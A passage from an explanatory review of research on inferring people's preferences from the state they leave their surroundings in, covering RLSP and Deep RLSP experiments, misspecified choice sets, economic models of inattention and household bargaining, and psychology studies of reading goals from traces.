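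But people don't always agree, which makes it harder to decide which assumptions to build in. The paper cites one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's views of their own values changed with the order of the questions. So asking Alice helps only if the agent already has some idea of when to believe her answers.

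The result matters less in practice than it may seem, because it rules out learning from observation alone, which no working system does. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest assumptions might be enough and that data could supply the rest. A language model trained on a vast amount of what people write about each other has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions, but it may not have absorbed the right ones for Alice.

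### Means and ends

Some ambiguity remains even if the agent knows that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and knows all her options. In that case the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their long-run values. This leaves the rewards themselves open, because different rewards can add up to the same differences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity. One can attach any number, called a *potential*, to each state, and change the rewards as follows without affecting behaviour:

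new reward = old reward + potential of the next state − potential of the present state

(If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the potential of the next state shrinks by the same factor.)

Suppose Alice packs a suitcase because she gets 10 points from a holiday. If a packed suitcase in the hall has a potential of 4, she gets 4 points for packing it and 6 for leaving with it, and loses 4 if she unpacks it. Packing and leaving still totals 10 points, and packing and unpacking still totals zero, so Alice behaves the same way. The agent can't tell whether she likes packed suitcases or only wants the holiday.

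The ambiguity does no harm while nothing else changes, but a robot introduces new actions and a new schedule. If Alice has cancelled her trip and the robot's shift ends at six, the second reward function gives the robot 4 points for packing a suitcase nobody needs.

Seeing the same person under different circumstances helps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the things that can narrow down the reward. If the agent sees Alice in a year with no holidays and the suitcase stays in the cupboard, it can rule out that she loves packed suitcases. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that no number of environments is certain to solve the problem they describe, because a strange planner can be equally strange in all of them.

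Another remedy is to fix one unknown and solve for the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that behaviour doesn't identify preferences and beliefs together without further restrictions. In some settings, though, the analyst already knows the reward. A player who is serving wants to win the game, so the analyst can take that as given and work out what the player believes. A household's goals are seldom clear enough to do this.

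### Options the observer cannot see

Economists who study what people buy have long had to infer preferences without knowing which options each person had. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a person could choose from all the options, their choice shows that they prefer it to everything else, but if they had only one option, it shows nothing about their preferences. Most choices fall somewhere between these two cases.

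*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) begins with an impossibility much like Armstrong and Mindermann's. If people may overlook anything, any preferences fit any choices, because a person may have ignored every option they didn't choose. The paper then adds one assumption, that removing an option the person was ignoring doesn't change which options they consider.

Suppose Alice buys coffee A. The shop stops selling coffee B, which she never bought, and she switches to coffee C. The method assumes that removing a coffee she ignores doesn't change which others she considers. Under that assumption, she must have been considering B, and since she was buying A at the time, she prefers A to B. The inference depends on her seemingly irrational switch, so the method can't infer the preferences of a shopper who buys A every week whatever else is on the shelf. The assumption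 can fail, for instance if Alice finds a crowded shelf overwhelming and notices more of it when the shop removes something.

*What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses price changes instead. Suppose customers have a default product, such as the insurance plan they had last year. If they compare every option, raising the default's price by $100 should make as many of them switch as cutting every rival's price by $100. But inattentive customers won't notice a cut in rivals' prices, while a rise in their own bill may prompt them to start comparing. A difference between the two responses is evidence of inattention.

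As a simplified example, suppose 100 of 1,000 customers normally switch away from the default each year. If all the rivals get $100 cheaper, 120 switch, and if the default gets $100 more expensive, 180 do. The two changes are equivalent for a customer who is paying attention, so the extra 60 switches must come from more people paying attention, and their number must have risen by half. The original share paying attention is less certain. It was at least 12%, since 120 people switched when the rivals got cheaper, and at most two-thirds, since a larger share couldn't rise by half. More price changes would narrow the range.

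Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that in two widely used families of models, the full pattern of such differences identifies both preferences and attention. They tested this in a laboratory experiment where people chose from known subsets of ten goods. Their method used only the choices and accurately recovered how often each good had been available and what people preferred.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied their method to Medicare drug insurance in the United States, where more than 90% of people stay with the plan they have. A robot that assumed people choose optimally would infer that they like their plans. The study found that much of the inertia came from inattention, but that getting used to a new plan was also a real burden. Switching everybody to a cheaper plan, with the right to opt out, would bring almost no benefit on average, but switching only those who would save at least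 $300 would bring a large benefit.

Barseghyan and colleagues assume much less and accept a vaguer answer. They studied the car insurance deductibles (the part of a claim the household pays itself) that 111,890 households chose. They assumed only that each household considered at least three of the five available deductibles. A household could therefore have overlooked at most two better options, so its choice must be one of its three favourites.

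Their data show that people missed options. About 15% of households chose a $200 deductible, which almost none of them should have wanted. Going from $100 to $200 saved the same amount on the premium as going from $200 to $250, but it added $100 to what the household would pay after an accident, compared with $50 for the second step. Anyone who found the first step worth taking should have taken the second as well. For their choices to make sense, at least 76% of all households must have failed to consider one or more deductibles.

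Assuming so little leaves a wide range of possible answers. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the average household would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss. A rival model put the figure between $211 and $216, but it was more precise only because it assumed that each deductible had its own chance of being considered and that this chance was unrelated to attitudes to risk. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that this kind of assumption is risky because a hidden fact about people, such as being short of cash, can affect both what they want and which options are open to them.

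If a household might have considered only one option, the method of Barseghyan and colleagues gives no information unless the researcher can put an upper bound on how many households did. Likewise, in the building with 20 cats, the maximum fell below 100 only with an upper bound on the number of strict leases.

All these methods need the options, prices or people to vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also has an analyst observe one inattentive decision-maker in several environments with different rewards, but this still yields only ranges of possible preferences and attention costs. A robot that looks around a kitchen once sees no such variation, so it would be much worse placed than a shopping agent with years of receipts and the shop's old price lists.

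### Limits inferred from what people never do

Inverse constraint learning reverses the usual problem: the learner is given the person's goal and infers what is stopping them. In an early version, which Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed in 2020, the learner works out how a capable person with that goal would behave without constraints. It then looks for behaviour that should be common but never occurs, and adds the constraint that rules out the most of it.

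Say Alice often goes from the kitchen to the front door, and the shortest way is through the lounge. An unconstrained person would go that way 70% of the time. If Alice takes the corridor on all 20 of 20 trips, something is keeping her out of the lounge, because the probability of this happening by chance is 0.3 to the power of 20, or about one in 29 billion.

A strong dislike of the lounge would have the same effect as a locked door. Telling these apart requires detours of different sizes. If Alice dislikes going through the lounge as much as losing 5 points, she will put up with a detour that loses her 1 point but will usually go through the lounge to avoid one that loses her 10. If she never goes through, either her dislike is larger than that or she can't go in. Watching other people also helps, because if visitors walk through the lounge freely, the door isn't locked.

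The method also doesn't show whether the limit applies only to Alice or to the robot as well. She may be staying out of the lounge because a baby is asleep there, in which case the robot should keep out too. But if she stays out because her knee can't manage a step, she might be glad of a robot that fetched things from there.

An observer applying inverse constraint learning to the flat without a cat would assume that Alice wants a cat and correctly infer that her lease forbids one. With inverse reinforcement learning, the observer would assume that the lease allows cats and infer that she doesn't want one. Each method requires the observer to assume one unknown in order to infer the other, and the photographs fit both conclusions equally well.

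### A user who is still learning

People also leave things in a state they don't want because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees everything such a person does but none of the rewards. What the observer can infer about the person's preferences depends on how the person learns.

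One possibility is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. For example, Bob might try out the grind settings on a new coffee machine until he settles on setting 2. An observer who always guesses that Bob's latest choice is his favourite will do almost as well as Bob. If rewards lie between zero and one, the observer's total shortfall over any period is at most one point more than Bob's.

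In general, the robot cannot recover how much Bob values the other settings. The proof again compares two worlds, one where the other settings make undrinkable coffee and one where all the settings taste the same. If Bob chooses setting 2 every day, he has no regret in either world. The two reward functions are a fixed distance apart, so any estimate will be at least half that distance from one of them, no matter how many days have passed. This error matters when setting 2 breaks and the robot has to choose another.

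The other possibility is that Bob keeps making Boltzmann-style mistakes while his estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can then recover all the values, up to a constant, from how often Bob chooses each option, because his mistakes show how bad he thinks the alternatives are. If he uses setting 2 on 73% of days and setting 3 on 27%, setting 2 is worth about one point more to him. The observer's average error shrinks towards zero as the record grows, provided that Bob keeps choosing every setting often enough and the observer knows how reliable he is.

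| What the observer wants to know | Learner with no regret | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is best | Possible | Conjectured |
| How often the person would choose each option in the long run | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Possible |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that a perfect Boltzmann learner is an odd model of a person with limited abilities, since such a person would have to know the values exactly to err in the right proportions. Their guarantees also require seeing the whole sequence of choices. A robot that finds the machine on setting 3 may have arrived on Bob's second day, while he was still experimenting, so setting 3 may not be the one he prefers.

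### Two flatmates and one thermostat

When several people share a home, each limits what the others can choose. Suppose Alice and Bob share a flat. Alice would like the thermostat at 18 degrees and Bob would like it at 22, so they always keep it at 20. If Alice moves out and her agent sets the heating in her new flat to match the old one, she will be too warm.

A simple model of the compromise is

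temperature = (Alice's say × Alice's ideal) + (Bob's say × Bob's ideal)

where the two shares of say add up to one. The robot sees one number and has three unknowns: two ideals and how the say is divided. A temperature of 20 also fits an Alice who wants 19 and has three-quarters of the say while Bob wants 23. It fits an Alice who wants exactly 20 and a Bob who has no say at all. Another thousand days at 20 degrees would leave all these possibilities open, just as another thousand photographs would leave the question of the cat open.

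Variation in who is home helps here too. If the thermostat goes to 18 whenever Alice is home alone and to 22 whenever Bob is, the robot can learn which temperature each prefers, then infer from their compromise that they have an equal say. This assumes that each of them wants the same temperature alone as in company, which is false if Bob turns the heating down when he has to pay for it by himself.

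Economists have developed this idea furthest for couples' spending and working hours. In the collective model of the household, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, each member has their own preferences. The main assumption is that the household decides efficiently, meaning that no other decision would have made one member better off without making another worse off. If the members care about their own consumption and leisure, and everything they consume is private, the household behaves as though it first divided its money and each member then spent their share.

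An economist who observes how each person's working hours respond to wages and other income can recover how the division changes, but not who had more to begin with. It helps to observe a change that shifts bargaining power without affecting what anybody wants, such as a change in which parent receives child benefit. In the flat, moving the thermostat into Bob's bedroom might do the same. If the temperature then rises to 21, Bob is probably the one who likes it warmer.

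The thermostat is a harder case than spending, because the flatmates can't divide up the temperature. Efficiency may also fail, since two people who aren't on speaking terms may leave the heating at a temperature they both dislike.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers several people's reward functions at once from their joint behaviour. The result depends on how we assume they respond to one another. If the robot treats Alice and Bob as a team with one shared goal, it will infer that the goal is 20 degrees. Suppose instead that each acts alone, that discomfort is the square of the distance in degrees from their ideal, and that getting up to change the dial adds 4 points of discomfort. Then 20 degrees shows only that neither is uncomfortable enough to get up, so both ideals lie between 18 and 22. If Alice expects Bob to turn the dial straight back, she has no reason to touch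 it, so her ideal could be anything.

Lindner and colleagues admit that their method ignores that "each agent will have constraints imposed upon them by other agents", and they expect such settings to need new algorithms. In this flat, an algorithm that assumed a single user would treat Alice as free to choose any temperature. It would infer that she prefers 20 degrees, with more confidence the longer the two of them kept to their compromise.

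## Simulation experiments with artificial users

To check whether a robot has inferred someone's preferences correctly, a researcher has to know them, which is hard with real people. With an artificial user, the researcher chooses a reward function, works out what state a person with that reward function would have left their surroundings in, and compares the robot's inference with the original. Most of the evidence that RLSP works comes from tests like this. The simulated worlds are tiny, and the results are early.

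### Rooms, a toy train and a basket of apples

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are rooms divided into squares. They gave the robot an instruction that left out something Alice wanted, and the robot added the reward for following it to the reward it had inferred from the room. A test without the instruction would have shown little, because RLSP assumes that Alice has arranged the room to suit her. The inferred reward is therefore usually highest for the room exactly as it is, and a robot that followed only this reward would stand still. The robot's score was the share of Alice's true reward that it collected.

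The comparison included three other robots. One only followed the instruction. Another lost points whenever any feature differed from its initial state, which amounts to assuming that the person wanted everything in the room as it was. The last used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| Test | Instruction only | Keep every feature as found | Relative reachability | RLSP |
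|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train mentioned in the instruction | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train not mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

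The toy train is the clearest test of whether a robot can tell what Alice controlled. It runs round its track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that tries to keep every feature as it found it breaks the train immediately, because it loses points as the train moves and a broken train stays still. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, because no preference of Alice's would help explain it. But it gives a negative weight to a broken train, because Alice could easily have stepped on the train and didn't.

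With the relative reachability penalty, the robot also avoids damaging the train, since nobody can undo the damage. But the penalty uses no information about Alice, so the robot also avoids permanent changes that she would welcome. In the battery test, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and the supply of batteries is never restocked. There were two batteries at the start, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. If the instruction mentions only the purple door, the robot leaves the last battery unused under both penalties, and the train stops. With RLSP, the robot infers that Alice used a battery to keep the train running, and it does the same.

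RLSP also infers, wrongly, that Alice dislikes having batteries around. Someone who wanted to get rid of batteries would have left the room in almost the same state as someone who wanted the train to run. This doesn't matter in the test, where both preferences lead the robot to put the battery in the train. In a house with no train, a robot with the inferred weights might throw the batteries away.

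In the apple test, the robot gets no instruction, so it has to infer its task from the state of the room. It sees two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice began. RLSP gives a positive weight to apples in the basket, and the robot continues picking apples. RLSP again infers some false preferences, including a slight one for carrying apples, but they don't stop the robot from completing the task.

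### The vase that Alice never passed

RLSP fails the last test. The vase is far from Alice's route from the bottom left corner to her goal, but it is on the robot's route to the purple door. Since no reasonable history would have taken Alice past the vase, its survival is almost no evidence that she cares about it. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase. With either penalty, the robot avoids the vase, because the penalties don't depend on what Alice did.

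RLSP has judged the evidence correctly here, and the damage comes from acting as though a weight of zero meant that Alice didn't mind.

In that test the robot knew where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues instead had it assume that she might have started anywhere, it avoided the vase. If she had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the possible histories now included some in which she took a longer route and left it intact.

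Shah and colleagues find it counterintuitive that uncertainty improves the result, and explain that a robot that knows the starting point considers only a few histories and can read too much into them. But the uncertain robot was also lucky. Alice started in the corner and never had to step around the vase, yet the robot gave her credit for doing so. It would have inferred the same preference if she had not cared about vases.

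Uncertainty about the starting point also corrected a mistake. In the room with the nearer vase, a robot that knew the starting point inferred that Alice slightly liked standing on carpets, because most routes to her door crossed one. This inference disappeared when the robot allowed that she might have started elsewhere. But the uncertainty weakened the evidence about other preferences. The negative weight on broken vases shrank because Alice had no chance to break one in many of the additional histories the robot considered. The weight on apples in the basket also shrank, because one or two of them might have been there before she arrived.

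### How long Alice had been there

RLSP also needs to know how many steps Alice took before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues tried giving it the wrong number.

If the number of steps is too small, the robot learns little, because someone who has taken only one or two steps could have had almost any goal.

If the robot assumes Alice had more steps than she did, it still learns what to avoid, and may even be more careful, because the vase seems to have survived for longer. But it gets worse at working out what Alice wants done. Suppose she could pick an apple every ten steps and had only 20 steps, so she could have picked at most two. A robot that thinks she had 100 steps will conclude that she could have picked ten, and that apples can't matter much to her. In the battery test, the same mistake implies that Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which hardly any preference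 would explain.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a wrong number does limited harm, because at worst the robot falls back on its instruction. This is reassuring if the instruction is good, but in the apple test the instruction is blank, so the robot has nothing to fall back on.

A different error about time comes from RLSP's assumption that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. Suppose it arrives the day before she moves house and finds the living room full of packed boxes. The robot will conclude, as with the suitcase packed for a holiday, that she likes having boxes in her living room, and it may try to stop the removal van from taking them.

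In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe RLSP as highly sensitive to the number of steps. They instead consider past journeys of every length and allow for the person to be partway through. In one of their tests, someone is spelling a word with lettered blocks when a fire alarm goes off, and the observer has to work out the word from the unfinished stacks.

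The method assumes that the observer is equally likely to look in at any point along the person's path. Suppose Alice passes through three stages if she simply wants a room full of boxes: nothing packed, half packed and fully packed. If she is moving, there is a fourth stage, when she has gone. The chance of finding everything packed is one in three if she likes boxes and one in four if she is moving. The packed boxes are therefore almost no evidence either way, and the robot's conclusion depends mostly on what it believed beforehand. If it thought moving was 99 times as likely as a fondness for boxes, it should now think moving is about 74 times as likely.

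The robot has to include moving house among the possible goals before it can do this calculation. Chandra and colleagues give the observer a list of goals, such as three gems in a grid. A household robot would have to make its own list, though a language model could probably suggest moving house.

### Simulating backwards

RLSP sums over every possible history, which is feasible in a small grid but almost nowhere else. *Deep RLSP*, the scaled-up version by Lindner and colleagues, samples a few likely histories by working backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts the action the person just took, and another predicts the state before that action. Repeating these two predictions produces a possible history.

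The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using its current estimate of the person's preferences. If the features along the two paths differ, it adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This update is RLSP's gradient without the correction for chance.

Another network learns the features, so nobody has to write them by hand either. It learns to encode each state as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the original, and these numbers serve as the features. Lindner and colleagues kept this step separate from learning the reward because a single state contains too little information to show which features matter. A network that learned both together could reward only the exact state it had seen.

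"Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past" tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a pole that has to be balanced upright, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For each task, a policy was first trained on the true reward. One or more states from that policy's behaviour were then the only data given to Deep RLSP.

One baseline was a simplified version of the algorithm that ignores the past. It treats everything about the observed state as wanted and rewards the robot for reaching states with similar features. Another baseline was GAIL, an established imitation learning method, which was also given the action taken in each state and the state that followed. The scores below are averages over three runs, each with one observed state (one observed step for GAIL).

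| Task | Original policy | Deep RLSP | Whole state treated as wanted | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopping, where a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopping, where a fall loses points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

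Treating the whole state as wanted works very well for running backwards, where it scores more than twice as much as Deep RLSP and nearly matches the original. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single state specifies running unusually well. The state includes the speed of each joint, so a cheetah in mid-stride is visibly running. The cheetah's own actions also produce almost everything in that state, so an algorithm loses little by assuming that all of it is deliberate.

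The same shortcut fails completely at balancing the pole. Deep RLSP does better, with an average score of 303, but the standard error over its three runs is 299, which means that one run scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. Lindner and colleagues also added examples from an expert for this task, because a pole moved at random falls over so quickly that the networks never learned what a balanced one looks like.

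Neither Deep RLSP nor the simplified version is clearly better at running forwards. The simplified version scores higher with one observed state, while Deep RLSP scores higher with ten (6,917 to 6,245), and the scores vary a lot from run to run.

Deep RLSP does better on unusual skills. It learned to balance fairly well from one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell on its back. The simplified version produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match the original reasonably well, perhaps because a cheetah in mid-air could be doing many things. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, since their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

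They also ran both versions in the gridworlds, with hand-written features. Deep RLSP behaved exactly as RLSP had. The simplified version broke the toy train and inferred that batteries should not be used up. It picked apples but avoided the furthest tree, because it also rewarded the robot for staying where it had started. So the simplification works for a running cheetah but fails in rooms where some things move by themselves and others are there only for Alice to use.

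Several of the failures matter for using the method in a home. Errors in the backward guesses build up, so the algorithm looked back ten steps at most, and results got worse when it looked back 30. Ten steps is a very short history for a flat that someone has lived in for years. The algorithm also needed an accurate simulator. When it learned the forward dynamics itself, the resulting behaviour didn't carry over to the real environment. The rewards inferred for balancing and jumping were good enough to follow loosely but not to maximise, since the behaviour got worse when Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on them for longer.

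### Options the person never had

In the tests so far, the robot had an accurate model of what Alice could do. Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when that model is wrong, as with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person crossing a 20-by-20 grid that contains lava and a goal. The person always takes the best route from a limited set, and may gain or lose points for touching lava and for each step. The robot sees the chosen route but is wrong about which other routes were available. Freedman and colleagues sorted the possible mistakes into five classes and ran 24 cases of each, six in each of four grids.

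They measured *regret*, which here means the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that has the right choice set. Regret can be negative, because a mistaken belief about the options sometimes brings the robot's estimate of the preferences closer to the truth. In the table, the "best route" is the best of all the routes that either the person really had or the robot imagines.

| What the robot gets wrong | Did the person have the best route? | Average regret |
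|---|---|---|
| It overlooks some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| It imagines routes the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| It does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It imagines routes the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| It does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a typical mistake did no harm. The averages differ because of a few cases with very high regret.

In four of the classes, the robot imagines options its user lacked, and in two of those this is its only mistake. These options do little damage if they are no better than what she chose. If the robot wrongly believes that Alice could have painted her walls brown, but she prefers beige to brown anyway, it learns nothing false from her choosing beige. Imagined options mislead the robot when they are better than any she had. If Alice would have preferred green walls but her landlord forbids them, the robot will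 take the beige walls as evidence that she prefers beige to green.

The worst class combines both mistakes. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the other route and assumes there are several shorter ones with less lava. Because the chosen route is the worst of those the robot considers, it concludes that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person dislikes both. Regret in this class reached 24.7 in one case.

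Freedman and colleagues say that imagining extra options can't by itself reverse the inference like this if the person had at least two real options. The robot's list must then include something worse than the person's choice. But many people have only one option, such as the shopper who noticed a single packet of peanuts or a tenant whose lease specifies the colour of the walls. If the robot imagines even one better alternative for them, what they have will look like the worst thing on its list.

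The study also includes a theorem about when wrong choice sets do no harm on average. Suppose that in one case Alice has two ways of getting to the front door and a robot assumes she has three, and in another she has three and a second robot assumes she has two. If she takes the corridor in both cases, the robots see the same choice, but each interprets it using the choice set that is correct for the other. The second robot therefore gains whatever the first loses by its mistake. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

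That is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. In practice, though, robots are unlikely to make the two mistakes equally often. A robot that assumes people can do anything physically possible will always consider too many options, never too few. The theorem also requires the person to choose the same thing from either list, and this fails for a tenant who would paint her walls green if she could.

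All these experiments used demonstrations, in which the robot watches the whole route, rather than states. Freedman and colleagues explain that their framework would apply to a state by taking the choice set to be every state the person could have reached in the time available. The apple mistake is then a case of a wrong choice set, because a robot that assumes Alice had 100 steps counts full baskets among her options when she had no time to fill them.

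### Whether to assume too many options or too few

No robot will get the choice set exactly right, so it matters which way it errs. Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise assuming a large set, because the robot is then less likely to leave out something the person could have done, and so less likely to make the worst class of error.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend that a robot err toward assuming a person had too few options rather than too many. In their example, someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee using a joystick so hard to control that the best this person can do is spill three-quarters of the cup. A robot that thinks the person could have moved the arm in any way will conclude that they want the coffee spilled. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks the best available option, a robot that assumes too many options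 can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing.

The robot compares what the person did only with similar or easier actions, such as the same movement with some joystick commands left out. Those alternatives spill even more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. The method did better than one that assumed unlimited options, both in four simulated tasks and when ten students taught a real robot arm.

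The results of the two studies also differ on confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that robots that imagined extra options tended to be less sure of their conclusions than they should have been, but Jonnavittula and Losey found them to be too sure. How each study chose its options may explain some of this difference. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew them at random from routes that would be best for somebody, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey gave their simulated people particular handicaps, such as slow reactions or a short range of vision.

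The second study seems the better guide to inferring preferences from a home, because its simulated people lack good options for the same kind of reason that real people do. But a robot that follows its advice and assumes Alice could hardly have done anything else will learn almost nothing from her intact vase, which is evidence of her preferences only because she could have broken it. Waiting for her to reveal her options doesn't help much either. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone who can either tilt a mug or tip it right over, and strongly prefers tilting, has at most a 29% chance of tipping it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

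A robot can also be wrong about why the person acted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan's finding that a learner does worse when it wrongly assumes a person is teaching it than when it wrongly assumes a person is just doing the task. Alice didn't arrange her flat to teach a robot, so a robot should not assume that she did.

### Newer work on arranged scenes

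The closest recent research lets the robot observe more than a single state. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help a partner build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant infers the plan from its partner's actions as they build together, so it can correct a wrong guess.

In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) paid 72 people to arrange household objects in virtual pantries, fridges and cupboards, then tested how well several programs could put away more objects as each person would have done. A program that saw only the current, half-filled shelves chose the right place 37% of the time. One that also saw five of the person's earlier arrangements was right 59% of the time.

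Part of that gap comes from the programs themselves, because only the better one used a language model. It was an early version of GPT-4, so current models would probably do better. On crowded shelves, the program given only the current scene did about as well as one given a single earlier arrangement, which suggests that a full shelf is informative by itself. But accidents, such as a coffee mug that had ended up in the fridge, easily led the best program to wrong inferences.

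The participants in this study were real people, but they had complete control over the arrangement. Each worked alone in a virtual room and could put any object on any shelf without effort. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind household arrangements: practicality, habit, keeping related things together and common sense. At home, a pan may be on the low shelf because it is heavy, and a robot that ignored practicality would mistake the pan's position for a personal preference.

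### Users who optimise by construction

The simulated users in these experiments all satisfy the optimisation assumption because the researchers built them that way. Lindner and colleagues took their states from policies trained to maximise the true reward, and the people in the grids of Freedman and colleagues always took the best available route. The experiments can therefore show whether an algorithm recovers preferences from a state that somebody has optimised, but not how often real rooms have been optimised.

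In a simulation, the programmer also decides what Alice can control and what happens by itself. Alice has no control over the toy train's position and complete control over the vase, so the robot never faces the doubtful cases in between. The gridworlds leave out landlords, second residents and people who are too busy to tidy up. When Lindner and colleagues repeated the gridworld tests, they increased the weight on the inferred reward, relative to the instruction, until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had written instructions that they knew would lead to bad behaviour, whereas a robot in a real flat wouldn't know whether its instructions were bad.

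How much this matters depends on how inaccurate the inference becomes when real people differ from the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, more accurate models of people consistently gave more accurate estimates of the reward. For a robot in a home, improving the model means finding out what people actually control by studying them and the traces they leave.

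## Psychology experiments on reading wants from traces

People infer what others want from rooms, desks and kitchens every day. Psychologists have studied how they do it, mostly by showing them a scene and asking what an absent person wanted. Separate experiments test whether people allow for what someone couldn't control. People are good at reconstructing what happened, but they allow for constraints much less reliably.

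### A pile of crumbs

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) proposed that people infer a stranger's goal through *event reconstruction*, working out what the stranger must have done. Participants saw plans of a room on a seven-by-seven grid, with up to three doors and sometimes a few walls. Three corners were the person's possible goals, and a pile of cookie crumbs lay on one square. Participants judged which corner the person wanted and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used.

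The model of how people do this has two steps:

p(door and goal | crumbs) is proportional to p(crumbs | door and goal) × p(door and goal)

p(crumbs | door and goal) = the sum of p(crumbs | path) × p(path | door and goal) over every path

This is almost the same sum as in RLSP, with a door and a goal in place of a reward function. More direct paths to the goal are more probable. The person is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on the way, so p(crumbs | path) is one divided by the number of steps in the path if it crosses the square with the crumbs, and zero if it doesn't.

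Suppose a room has one door, a fridge in one corner and a sofa in another. Every shortest route to the fridge takes five steps and crosses the square with the crumbs, so the chance of finding crumbs there is one in five if the person wanted the fridge. The shortest routes to the sofa take ten steps and only half of them cross that square, so the chance is one in 20 if the person wanted the sofa, which makes the crumbs four times as likely under the fridge explanation.

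Forty Americans judged 23 of these rooms. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they were unsure about the same rooms for which the model gave uncertain answers. An alternative model that used only simple features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, had a correlation of 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers.

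Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The drawings were about 17,000 times more probable under the model than under random wandering, but that is a weak baseline. The corners and doors in the drawings are better evidence, because they closely matched the answers of the first group, who had drawn nothing (a correlation of 0.89).

In the last experiment, 40 participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. A robot in a shared flat has to make the same kind of judgment whenever it finds something out of place. The correlation in this experiment fell to 0.76, and with only 15 rooms, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.91. People struggled most when the evidence only slightly favoured one answer.

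All these figures measure agreement with a model rather than accuracy, because nobody had actually walked through the rooms or dropped the crumbs. The instructions also told participants that the person had gone directly to one of the three corners, which effectively gave them the optimisation assumption.

### Work interrupted partway

Chandra and colleagues ran three studies of 200 people each to compare human judgements with their method, which allows for finding someone in the middle of a task. The rooms were more complicated than those with the crumbs. In some, a person had to fetch a key before they could reach a gem behind a locked door. The model's answers again correlated strongly with people's, and it needed only ten imagined histories for each possible goal, whereas the earlier method had used more than 300,000. Ten is few enough that people might conceivably do something similar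 in their heads.

In the task with the half-spelled word, participants also judged which lettered blocks the person had touched. This is a small example of the control problem, because the person had placed some blocks and left others where they happened to be. Participants' judgments largely matched the model's.

In one demonstration, the option a person wants most is missing. A student walks round a wall, sees a Lebanese food truck parked there and turns back towards a Korean one. From a single picture of the student on the way back, the model infers that the student's favourite is Mexican food, which neither truck sells. Chandra and colleagues did not collect human answers for this picture, but earlier research found that people draw similar conclusions when they see the whole walk. Someone who saw only the empty Korean food carton afterwards would have no reason to think the student preferred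 Mexican food.

### Order as a sign that somebody was there

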